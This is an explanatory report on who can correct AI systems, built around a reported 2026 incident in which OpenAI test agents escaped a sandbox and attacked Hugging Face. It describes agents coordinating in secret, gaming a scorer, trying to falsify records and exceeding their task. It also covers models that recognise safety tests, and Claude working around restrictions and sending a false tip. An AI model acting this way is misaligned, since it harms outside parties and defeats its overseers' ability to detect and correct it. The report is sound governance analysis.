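# Governability of AI systems: who can correct a system, and what follows when no one can

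## What it takes to correct an AI system

An AI system is governable when some person or institution can notice that it is going wrong and then change it, stop it or repair the damage. This depends partly on engineering (whether the system has an off switch that works) and partly on institutions (who may use the switch, and who must). Nearly all AI laws, company safety policies and government standards rest on the assumption that someone can correct the system, which is usually true. But programmers have also built systems that run on many strangers' machines, and systems whose makers deliberately gave up the power to alter them. These raise the question of whether anyone can govern a system that nobody can correct.

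A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer produces by training the model on data. Running a model takes compute, meaning processors and the data centres or desktop machines that house them. On its own, a language model only turns text into more text. An AI agent is a model connected to tools and a memory so that it can act over many steps, such as sending email, running code and spending money. The harness is the software that connects the model to these and sets the agent's instructions and limits. The operator is whoever starts the agent and gives it its goals, and is often not the developer.

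### Five steps

Correcting an AI system requires five things. Someone has to notice the fault. Someone has to trace it to a particular system and its operator. Someone with authority has to decide what to do. Someone has to carry out that decision by a means that works on the running system, such as deleting weights, revoking an account or freezing funds. And someone has to repair the harm already done.

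Suppose a hospital uses software to rank emergency patients by urgency, and after an update the software starts scoring older patients with serious infections as less urgent than they are. Each nurse occasionally sees an odd score and overrides it, but the pattern shows up only if someone compares the scores with what later happened to the patients. If that is nobody's job, the software keeps misranking patients. The hospital's oversight committee, contract and off switch don't help, because no one knows there is a reason to use them.

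Suppose a doctor does run the comparison. The fault might be in the vendor's model, in a threshold the hospital set itself, or in a feed from the patient-record system that has started to drop temperature readings. If the hospital blames the model when the fault is in the feed, the vendor will retrain a model that already works, and patients will keep waiting. Suppose instead that the doctor traces the fault correctly but reports it to an office with no power over the tool. The office forwards the letter to a committee that could change the tool but has no duty to reply, and nothing changes.

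If the committee does order the tool off, someone still has to shut down software that may run on the vendor's servers and feed its scores into other products, such as bed allocation. By then, some patients will have gone home who should have stayed. To find them, the hospital needs records of which patients received which score from which version of the tool. Without those records, it can prevent further harm but do little for the patients already hurt.

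In practice, the steps don't always happen in this order. A prudent hospital would switch the tool off at the first bad sign and trace the fault afterwards, which is a good reason to have an off switch that works without a diagnosis. The hospital still needs the diagnosis before it can safely switch the tool back on.

Detection and correction can fail separately, even in a single model. *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Ruddell, 2026) defines governability as the degree to which a model's errors are detectable before it commits to an output and correctable afterwards. It calls a model "monitor only" if it gives a warning sign but does not respond to correction, and "steer blind" if it would respond to correction but gives no warning. The experiments used a handful of small, older models and are no guide to current ones, but the distinction applies reasonably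 well to other systems. For example, a triage tool with an excellent off switch is steer blind if there is no outcome data to show when it should be switched off.

### Authority and capacity

Correction authority is the recognised right to order a correction. Correction capacity is the practical ability to detect a system's faults and then change, stop or repair it. In the triage example, the committee had the right to order the tool off, but someone else, perhaps an engineer at the vendor, had the means to do it. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) draws on a similar distinction that the political scientist Stephen Krasner made about states. For Krasner, authority is a right that others recognise, while control can rest on force or technical means whether or not anyone recognises it. He added that a long enough loss of control can undermine the claim to authority as well. Hu and Rong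 use the term "override power" for the ability to intervene decisively when something in a computer system must stop.

*Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review of how institutions revise their commitments to AI, describes two hypothetical hospitals that would struggle to correct an AI system for different reasons. In the first, an oversight committee can order a system's suspension, but the hospital has no safe way to run the service without it. If suspending a triage tool would leave nobody to sort the patients, for example, a responsible committee may well leave a faulty tool running. In the second, moving to a different system would be technically easy, but nobody is obliged to consider a well-founded complaint.

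A fallback is therefore part of the means of correcting a system, and Tran is strict about what counts as one. A list of other vendors or a contract clause that allows termination is weak evidence. A migration that staff have tested or a funded continuity plan is better evidence. For triage, the test would be whether the hospital still has nurses who could rank patients by hand tonight. Tran grants that keeping these nurses in practice costs money even in years when nothing goes wrong, and no hospital can eliminate every dependency.

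At the hospital where switching is easy, failures to correct the system are harder to notice. Evidence of a fault can fail to lead to a correction because nobody records it, nobody listens to the people who have it, or it reaches people who lack the power to act. Trade secrets hinder inspection, and employees who need their jobs keep their doubts to themselves. Someone with the power to act may also read the evidence and decide not to. Tran does not count that as a failure in itself, because a hospital can keep a system after a review and still be able to correct it, as long as the reasons are on record and the decision stays open to revision.

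No one knows how many real institutions resemble either hospital. Tran reviewed national AI indicators from the OECD, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank and found that they largely do not measure correction or the feasibility of exit.

In February 2020 the US military adopted five ethical principles for AI, set out in the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*. The fifth requires AI to be "governable". Engineers are to build systems that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and the department is to keep "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The principle covers detecting problems and stopping the system, but not repairing it.

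The principle's standing is now unclear. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 left out the ethics principles, according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026), though it did not explicitly rescind the older preference for "meaningful human control" over autonomy in war. In June, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), it requires fielded systems to be "robust, steerable, controllable". It also requires agencies to ensure that no one, including suppliers, can switch off, weaken or alter a system on which American forces depend without prior approval. The memorandum therefore still requires control but limits who may exercise it. A developer that found a fault in its own model after the military had come to rely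 on it would apparently need permission before fixing it.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a four-point scale to compare institutional arrangements for correcting an AI system. An arrangement is strong if a statute lets an outside body correct, modify or halt the system and that body has demonstrably used the power. It is adequate if the power exists and has been used, but its scope or enforcement is limited. It is strained if correction comes mainly from voluntary compliance or a company's internal procedures, and failing if no external mechanism exists.

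Rost rates the US Food and Drug Administration, which can recall medical devices that contain AI, as strong, and rates both sentencing software in American state courts and the EU AI Act as adequate. Rost gives a rating of strained to the nuclear inspection regime that people often propose as a model for AI (a state can leave the underlying treaty on 90 days' notice) and to the voluntary commitments of the leading AI laboratories. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models before release when the companies let it, is rated as failing. It cannot compel a company to disclose anything, change a model or hold back a release.

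These are one analyst's judgments. The laboratories oddly rank above the institute on a scale of external correction because the scale counts authority and capacity together. The laboratories are well able to fix their own models, but nobody outside can make them do so, and Rost concedes that a reviewer could reasonably mark them as failing. The institute has some ability to notice a fault but no power to do anything about it.

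Rost also observes that a regulator can order a shutdown without understanding how the system works inside, and infers that correction depends more on the design of institutions than on how capable the AI is. That seems right for ordering a shutdown and stopping the system, but doubtful for noticing that a shutdown is needed. The same paper reports that frontier models can recognise safety tests with nearly 80% accuracy and adjust their behaviour in response, so a regulator may never learn that such a model should be shut down.

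### Two ways to have no corrector

All of these yardsticks assume that there is someone to hold to them. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, examine what happens when there is not. Their subject is AI that runs on shared networks with no central owner, but the analysis is general. Licences, impact assessments, fines and prison sentences, they argue, all work by telling somebody something, and they all need the same four conditions. There has to be an identifiable person or organisation to tell. Breaches have to be observable. Some authority has to have jurisdiction. And the party in question has to be able to respond, which includes being able to alter the system. (Repairing the harm has no counterpart on this list, which concerns getting rules obeyed.)

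The conditions can fail in two ways. An accountability gap exists when nobody can identify a responsible party. An incapacitation gap exists when the responsible party is known but cannot alter the running system. The standard example of an incapacitation gap is Tornado Cash, a service that obscures the trail of cryptocurrency payments. It runs as a set of smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain, a ledger that thousands of computers maintain jointly. Smart contracts run as written, and there may be no one who can change them. Either gap can occur without the other, so there are four cases.

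| | The running system can still be stopped or changed | The running system is out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| **A responsible party is identifiable** | No gap: a hospital's triage tool, supplied under contract by a vendor that can update it | Incapacitation gap: Tornado Cash, whose developers courts could identify and convict |
| **No responsible party is identifiable** | Accountability gap: an agent working under a pseudonym, whose code a host could still shut down | Both gaps: the offspring of agents on Spore.fun, a project whose agents pay for their own computing and spawn new agents |

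The bottom right-hand cell is debatable. Hu and Rong hold that when agents produce offspring without any human decision, there is no human principal to address. A court might disagree and look for whoever launched the first generation. If it found them, Spore.fun would move up a row, beside Tornado Cash, because according to Hu and Rong even the original deployers cannot end the agents' execution or seize their funds.

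A system that its responsible party cannot control may not be entirely out of reach. An incapacitation gap concerns only what that party can do, and other people may still be able to influence the system. American sanctions sharply reduced the volume of money passing through Tornado Cash because intermediaries complied with them, but the contracts themselves were unaffected. Whether that counts as governing the system depends on whether the goal was to eliminate it or reduce its use. Hu and Rong think ownerless systems remain governable through rules built into the protocols they run on.

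Philosophers writing about machines and responsibility have usually asked a slightly different question, which is who deserves the blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that the maker or operator of a machine that learns cannot in principle predict what it will do, and so cannot fairly be held responsible for it. An older worry, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands, is that when many people contribute to an outcome, none of them individually meets the conditions for responsibility. Helen Nissenbaum applied this problem to computing in 1996 and added three further barriers to accountability: bugs that everyone accepts as inevitable, the habit of blaming the computer, and firms that own software without accepting liability for it.

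Whether anyone is to blame for a system's error is a separate question from whether anyone can correct the system. If nobody could have foreseen the triage tool's error, perhaps nobody is to blame for it, but the hospital can still switch the tool off. In 2024, a court sentenced Alexey Pertsev, a co-founder of Tornado Cash, to more than five years in prison, but the software kept processing transactions. Hu and Rong point out that the literature on responsibility gaps typically assumes that someone (a developer, an operator, a regulator) keeps the power to intervene, even when it is hard to say who was at fault.

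### Six places to intervene

Hu and Rong divide an AI system into six layers where someone might intervene to correct it. Each layer can be anywhere from tightly controlled to beyond anyone's control. The paper names some ways to intervene, such as cutting off money or revoking access, and the rest can be inferred from what each layer does.

| Layer | What it settles | Lever it normally offers | How the lever is lost |
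|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Who holds the weights | Withdraw the model or replace it | Anyone can download the weights and keep a copy |
| Training | Who trains and adjusts the model | Halt the training run, or retrain to remove the fault | People adjust the model on their own machines |
| Compute | Where the model runs | Shut down the machine | The agent moves to private hardware or to a marketplace of strangers' processors |
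| Harness | Which instructions, tools and limits apply | Rewrite the instructions or take away a tool | Anyone can copy an open-source harness and edit out the limits |
| Identity | Who the agent is and who stands behind it | Suspend the account, or serve an order on the operator | The only name on record is a blockchain address |
| Ownership | Who pays and who can overrule the agent | Cut the budget, revoke access, switch the agent off | The agent holds its own funds and keys, and nobody kept an override |

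Hu and Rong argue that the harness, not the model, mainly determines how a deployed agent behaves. That may be too strong, since training also shapes what a model will do under any given instructions. But one model can be used in thousands of agents that behave quite differently, and changing a harness takes hours, while training a new model takes far longer. For a corrector with access, the harness is often the quickest place to make a repair, but anyone who wants to remove the agent's limits can do so there just as quickly.

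Compute is a less reliable point of control than it seemed when large models needed large data centres, which can be located. Hu and Rong give the counterexample of a Mac Mini, a small desktop computer, running a compressed model of 27 billion parameters, which no scheme for monitoring cloud providers will detect.

Hu and Rong's larger claim is that governance can fail even when no single layer is entirely out of reach, because partial loosening at several layers adds up to a system that no one intervention can control. There is a simple counterargument. A running agent needs weights, a machine and a harness all at once, plus money if it rents the machine, so removing any one of these stops it. Hu and Rong grant something close to this in an earlier paper, where they say that an agent inherits protection from every layer beneath it and remains vulnerable to failures at any of them.

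Which of the two arguments holds depends on how easily the agent, or someone acting for it, can replace what it loses. If a cloud company closes the account but the operator has copies of the weights and harness and a second host ready, the closure achieves very little. If the weights are only on the developer's servers, spare hosting will not help. Hu and Rong base their argument on this kind of substitution. They write that an agent need not run on ownerless infrastructure, as long as the option exists and keeps getting cheaper, so that the agent can move when pressure comes. How easily an agent can do this is an empirical question of costs and delays, and the answer will differ between systems.

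Stopping an AI system takes less access than correcting it. A cloud host can shut an agent down but can't make it behave better, because that requires access to the harness or the weights. A hospital with a faulty triage tool ultimately wants one that ranks patients correctly, rather than no tool at all, so it needs the cooperation of whoever can change the faulty part.

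## A company that held every lever: the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was about as well placed to correct an AI system as anyone could be. It had trained the models its agents used, and it held the weights, set the agents' instructions, and controlled the computers they ran on. For three days that month, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, without OpenAI knowing. OpenAI could have stopped them at any moment, but it began to do so only on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut them out.

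### A test that left the laboratory

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI agent can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox, an environment that is supposed to have no open route to the internet. It also turned off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do at full strength. Two models took part in the break-in. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month. The other was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and that it never intended to release. OpenAI attributes most of the activity to the research model in its technical report, published on 26 August.

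Some of the tasks were probably impossible. The test has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. The agents looked for ways to cheat, got out of the sandbox and went to Hugging Face for material about the test. OpenAI and outside investigators disagree about what the agents wanted there, which matters to whoever has to retrain the model. OpenAI describes a search for the answers. The outside investigators were two staff members of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents could already produce the answers and mostly wanted clues about how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

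OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. METR reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had spent at least four hours on the message board before the attack began, more than 90% took part.

These counts are estimates. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and read about 1,300 transcripts, largely using AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact anything that was not public, though the investigators say they noted any redaction that was important to their conclusions. They could not run the research model themselves.

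The dates below come from OpenAI's report, apart from Hugging Face's own actions.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8–13 May | During training, agents stuck on tasks they cannot complete start leaving notes for one another on a shared internal service |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet by a route OpenAI did not intend; around this time an internal team sees some of the activity |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and let the run continue |
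| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocks out the shared service; staff discover that agents have taken control of it, and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its security tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
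| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence and connect the two investigations |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly admits that its models were responsible |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the research model and its relatives and locks away the weights |

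### Where the correction failed

Two weeks before the break-in, OpenAI staff investigated an alert of 27 June and found that agents in an ExploitGym run were using an internal service to message one another and move around the network. Their diagnosis was broadly correct, and the company could have ended the run, but the on-call staff advised that stopping it was not required.

So the first failure was the decision not to call a halt. A test of hacking ability can be expected to set off hacking alarms, which may be why this alarm did not seem to warrant one. But the agents were attacking OpenAI's own equipment, which was not part of the test.

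Staff had a second chance to intervene on 5 July, and this time they acted that day. They took the compromised service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, fixed the flaw by the next day and reported it to the service's maker. Any competent security team would do much the same after a break-in. But the intruders were OpenAI's own agents, and the company had not addressed their behaviour. It resumed such tests two days later, and agents were back on the internet within about a day.

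According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet know about the message board or see why it mattered. The on-call staff had known about it for eight days, and another team had seen signs of it in May. The company therefore had the evidence but no reliable way to get it to the people who could have acted on it.

OpenAI did not notice the break-in while it was happening. The alert that finally prompted a halt, on 19 July, concerned a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI did not link that attack to Hugging Face until a day later. The report's timestamps show roughly how long the delays were, counted from 04:38 UTC on 11 July, when agents first extracted internal information from a Hugging Face server.

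| Step | When OpenAI took it | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 19 July, 12:03 UTC | 8 days and 7 hours after the break-in began |
| Trace | To ExploitGym on 19 July; to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July | Hours, then about a day |
| Decide | By 17:37 on 19 July | At most 5½ hours after the alert |
| Carry out | Staff start stopping the tests at 17:37 on 19 July; they report the research model's family shut down by 23 July, then find and stop one more version on 29 July | Almost none to begin; 10 days to finish |
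| Repair | OpenAI starts removing the agents' footholds on 19–20 July and alerts Hugging Face on 20 July | About a day after the alert |

The halt came 22 days after the alert of 27 June and nearly eight weeks after an internal team first saw the problem. Almost all of that delay went on noticing, passing on what people knew and deciding. Once staff decided on a shutdown, they needed only hours to begin it.

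Although OpenAI owned the machines, the shutdown was less simple than that might suggest. OpenAI says it is now building tools to find and halt tests across the company by type of agent or task, so that responders can stop them "quickly and conclusively". Responders evidently had no such tool in July. On the day of the halt, agents also read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for sensors in its security monitoring. If the company had waited longer, it might have found the agents' activity even harder to notice.

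The agents also tried to falsify the record of their own actions. METR found signs of this in about 7% of the transcripts. The attempts all appeared to be small-scale tests aimed at the automatic scorer, and METR found no sign that the agents tried to deceive human staff. OpenAI maintains that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the monitors read different logs from the ones METR received.

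### What the victim could do alone

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion about 58 hours after it began, mostly over a weekend. Several of its security tools had picked up signs of trouble during the attack, but nobody combined these signs or raised their priority as they should have, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the company's later account. Hugging Face then cut network access, closed the flaws the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials, none of which required knowing whose agents they were.

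Hugging Face could not stop the agents themselves. The company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it did not know which model had powered the attack, or whether the attacker had used a commercial service with its limits removed or an open-weight model on private machines. A commercial provider could have closed the attacker's account, but if the model was open-weight, there might have been no one to contact. Hugging Face reported the matter to the police and told users to replace their access tokens.

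For that week Hugging Face faced what Hu and Rong call an accountability gap. The responsible party existed and could turn the agents off, so the gap was in what people knew. The agents kept running after Hugging Face shut them out, and the company could not be sure they would not return by another route.

Ignorance also made the diagnosis harder. Hugging Face first turned to commercial AI models to reconstruct thousands of automated actions, but the models' safety rules blocked requests that contained real attack code. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that these models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face finished the work on its own machines with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. Another developer's safeguards thus slowed the investigation of an attack by OpenAI's models, which had been running with safeguards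 off.

By 17 July the two companies were in contact, but neither knew that the attack had come from OpenAI. OpenAI had read about the intrusion and wanted to know whether its own data was safe. Three days later it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials that its investigators had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because the attacker had used them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face's evidence also contained the name of an OpenAI server. Each company had part of the evidence, and they had to talk to each other to connect it.

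Stopping the agents would not have cleaned up Hugging Face's systems, because only Hugging Face could remove what they had left there. The harm to customers was small. Hugging Face's timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, lists five datasets connected with the test as the only customer content the agents reached. The harm to the company was greater. By OpenAI's count, the agents ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Much of the repair was possible because the agents had destroyed so little. A Hugging Face employee told Forlini that they ran every destructive command to its cloud systems only as a simulation.

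### What each company changed

Hugging Face changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, also asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack and provide $100 million worth of computing to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

OpenAI encrypted the research model and withdrew it from use. It took the internal service that the agents had misused out of the test environment, and began to add barriers between test agents and the internet. The most relevant change is to how it decides whether to stop an activity. Automated monitors now read the agents' written reasoning during training and testing, and OpenAI aims to have them notify staff within 30 minutes of a suspicious sign. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes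 that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, the run continued unless someone made a case for stopping it. The company is also working out who may pause which activities, and how to end a test automatically when nobody answers an alert.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may well be true, but an alert reached staff two weeks before the break-in. The new rule for doubtful cases seems likely to matter more than the new monitors, provided people follow it when a pause is expensive.

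### OpenAI's defence and its critics

OpenAI's main defence is that the agents ran under conditions its customers never encounter. A developer has to measure a model's dangerous abilities without the usual restraints to know which ones it needs. In OpenAI's own experiments after the incident, its standard product instructions and harness cut the tendency to attack outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The company also describes the incident as a rare coincidence of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. It told the public within about a day of connecting its agents to the attack, and concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

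The argument about test conditions explains the agents' behavior better than it explains why nobody stopped them. A company that removes a model's restraints has more reason to monitor it. Forlini (2026) argues in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate, since the company did not know about the break-in for a week.

The trouble started in ordinary training, not in the hacking test. OODA Loop's *What Happened* stresses that models created the first message board there, and that OpenAI went on training them in those conditions. OpenAI's report largely supports this account. The first agents to leave notes were trying to fill in a spreadsheet and find a missing file, and in some training tasks OpenAI's scoring system rewarded agents that had cheated. Over one training run, agents came to probe off-limits parts of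 their environment more often. OpenAI's training had instilled these habits, though the better safeguards in its products may hold them in check.

No outsider has assessed the steps that failed. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover the company's safeguards, its investigation or its planned repairs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for independent investigators to lead or review inquiries into the worst incidents, with the ability to run the models involved. It also reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents defied their users, escaped a test or faked results.

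### Anthropic's late discovery

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, disclosed incidents of its own on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

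In July, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police marked it as spam. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

The tip did far less damage than the attack on Hugging Face, which is probably part of why it took much longer to come to light. When agents break into a company's servers, its security team can find the intrusion and announce it. A false tip looks like the others that police receive, so they have little reason to suspect an AI company. Detection of small errors like this depends almost entirely on whether the developer reads its own logs. Anthropic, like OpenAI, could have stopped its model at once, but for two months it didn't know that it needed to.

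### What outside bodies tried

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, began looking into AI companies before OpenAI's admission in July, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. It made the inquiry public on 30 September. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, and on 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. As of 4 November it had taken no formal action against either company, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

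The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, holds that companies must answer for what their systems do, and has said that logs show the systems following instructions rather than acting on their own. But METR found agents that acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and joined it anyway. Ferguson may still be right about responsibility, since a company can be responsible for a system that exceeds its instructions. But an investigator who expects to find a bad instruction may overlook a fault in the training.

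Florida sued OpenAI in June over harms to ChatGPT users. On 28 September its attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court for a temporary injunction. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the order would bar OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and would keep minors off ChatGPT. *Florida asks court to impose guardrails on ChatGPT* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports Uthmeier's argument that the company is unable to regulate its own technology properly. OpenAI replied that safe development starts with the measures companies take themselves. In late October, *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* (Hindustan Times) still described the injunction only as something Uthmeier had requested.

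The evidence from July partly supports Uthmeier's argument. OpenAI could stop and change its agents, but it was poor at recognising when it should. An injunction against new models would not improve that unless the independent guardrails included someone with access to the company's alerts and the authority to order a halt.

Other authorities want faster reporting. A federal task force that Ferguson co-chairs has ordered AI companies to report safety incidents immediately, according to Infobae. Australia's government wants AI companies to notify both the affected organisation and the country's signals intelligence agency, and hoped to introduce legislation before the end of 2026, according to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's weekly digest (ASPI, 2026). OpenAI had just apologised in Australia for unauthorised access to government systems and for its delay in disclosing it. Such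 a reporting duty would have helped Hugging Face only from 20 July, when OpenAI first had something to report. To help earlier, it would have to cover alerts like the one on 27 June, when the agents had not yet harmed anyone outside the company.

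## Laws that name who must correct a system

In July 2026 OpenAI decided for itself when to stop its agents. Legislators who don't want to leave such decisions to companies usually define a role, such as manufacturer or importer, and assign duties to whoever fills it. A regulator that finds a fault then knows whom to contact, and the company can't reply that correcting the system is somebody else's job. The law creates correction authority this way, but it works only if whoever fills the role also has the capacity to correct the system.

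### The EU AI Act, step by step

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, is the most detailed attempt to name who must correct an AI system. A *provider* puts an AI system on the market or into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses the system in its work. For an agent, the deployer will usually be the operator. A general-purpose model is one that can do many tasks and that other companies build into their products. Its developer counts as the provider of that model and has separate duties.

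The heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems. These are either safety components of regulated products, such as lifts, or systems for listed uses, such as hiring, policing and triaging emergency patients.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them while they run. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a legal analysis of how the Act fits systems that act on their own, overseers must be able to spot anomalies, override or reverse the system's output, and interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar that halts it in a safe state.

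Deployers have lighter duties than providers. A deployer must assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system as the provider's instructions direct, and suspend it if it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. But Gardhouse and colleagues point out that while the provider must design and describe oversight measures, nothing clearly obliges the deployer to put them in place. A hospital could assign a well-qualified doctor to oversee its triage tool and still never compare the tool's scores with patients' outcomes, unless the provider's instructions required it.

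*Article 20*, in the European Commission's online edition of the EU AI Act, requires providers to act immediately if they have reason to think that their high-risk system breaks the rules. They must fix, withdraw, disable or recall it. (Withdrawing a system keeps it from new customers, while recalling it takes it out of use by existing ones.) They must also tell distributors and deployers. If the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, the provider must investigate the cause and inform the authorities.

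EU authorities may find it hard to reach providers based outside the EU, so *Article 22* of the EU AI Act requires foreign providers of high-risk systems to appoint an authorised representative by written mandate before they offer the system in the EU. Article 54 has a similar rule for general-purpose models. Under the version of Article 54 on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the authorities may deal with the representative instead of the provider on any compliance question. A representative who has reason to believe that the provider is breaking the rules must end the mandate and tell the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

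The representative gives the AI Office someone to write to, but usually has no access to the model. The duty to resign gives the AI Office a warning, but it also removes the provider's contact in Europe just when the AI Office is likely to need one.

If the provider doesn't act, national market surveillance authorities, which police unsafe products, can. Under the European Commission's *Article 79*, an authority that has good reason to think a system presents a risk must evaluate it. If it finds a breach of the Act, it orders the company to fix, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. If the company doesn't comply, the authority must restrict or ban the system on its national market, or withdraw or recall it. Other member states and the Commission then have three months to object.

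Some of these measures don't need the company's cooperation. Gardhouse and colleagues note that authorities can ask internet companies to restrict access to an API, the connection through which customers' software reaches a model. That could cut off a foreign provider that doesn't respond to the authorities, but it wouldn't affect a copy of the model on a customer's own machine.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A systemic risk is a risk of large-scale harm across the EU from the most capable models. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

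### What applies in December 2026

Most of the duties to correct high-risk systems don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards were late and many countries hadn't set up their authorities.

| Provision | What it requires or allows | When it applies |
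|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | Providers design high-risk systems for oversight and stopping | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| Article 20 | Providers fix, withdraw, disable or recall faulty high-risk systems | Same dates |
| Article 22 | Foreign providers of high-risk systems appoint a representative | Same dates |
| Article 26 | Deployers monitor high-risk systems and suspend dangerous ones | Same dates |
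| Article 54 | Foreign providers of general-purpose models appoint a representative | Since 2 August 2025 |
| Article 79 | National authorities order corrections, then impose them | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Article 93 | The Commission requests changes to a general-purpose model, or its recall | Since 2 August 2026 |

So national authorities can order corrections, but most of the rules they would enforce have not yet taken effect. They can already act against banned practices, which since 2 December 2026 have included putting on the market an AI system intended to make realistic sexual images of people without their consent. But to recall a faulty triage tool this month, an authority would probably have to use another law, such as the rules on medical devices. Rost's rating of the Act as "adequate" for external correction seems too high for the period before the end of 2027.

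Even then, the high-risk rules won't cover a system that was on the market before the relevant date unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The European Union also extended this grace period to new copies of the same type and model, so a vendor could keep selling an unchanged triage tool for years. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An agent whose maker frequently rewrites its harness will presumably lose the exemption sooner, though the regulation doesn't specify how much change counts as significant.

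The law is stronger on general-purpose models. Their providers have had duties since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties for the most advanced models since August 2026. The Omnibus also put the AI Office in charge of most systems whose maker developed the underlying model. The office can inspect premises, order corrective measures and charge a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it fails to comply.

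The AI Office still depends on national governments for physical force, such as police to get inspectors through a locked door. When a national authority asks it to act against a company it supervises, the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. An intrusion can end long before then, as when OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for less than three days.

### What open-source developers don't have to do

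The Act doesn't cover AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, involve a banned practice or fall under its transparency rules, such as those for chatbots and synthetic images.

Developers of open-weight general-purpose models get a narrower exemption. If they release a model under a free licence and publish its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it, they don't have to supply technical documentation to the AI Office or to companies that build on the model. Developers based outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative there. All of them still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

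There is a reasonable case for this, since publication already reveals much of what the documents would contain, and many open-source developers are volunteers or small teams. But it makes correction harder, because a foreign developer of a smaller open-weight model may have nobody in Europe whom a regulator can contact, and anyone may already have downloaded a copy of the model.

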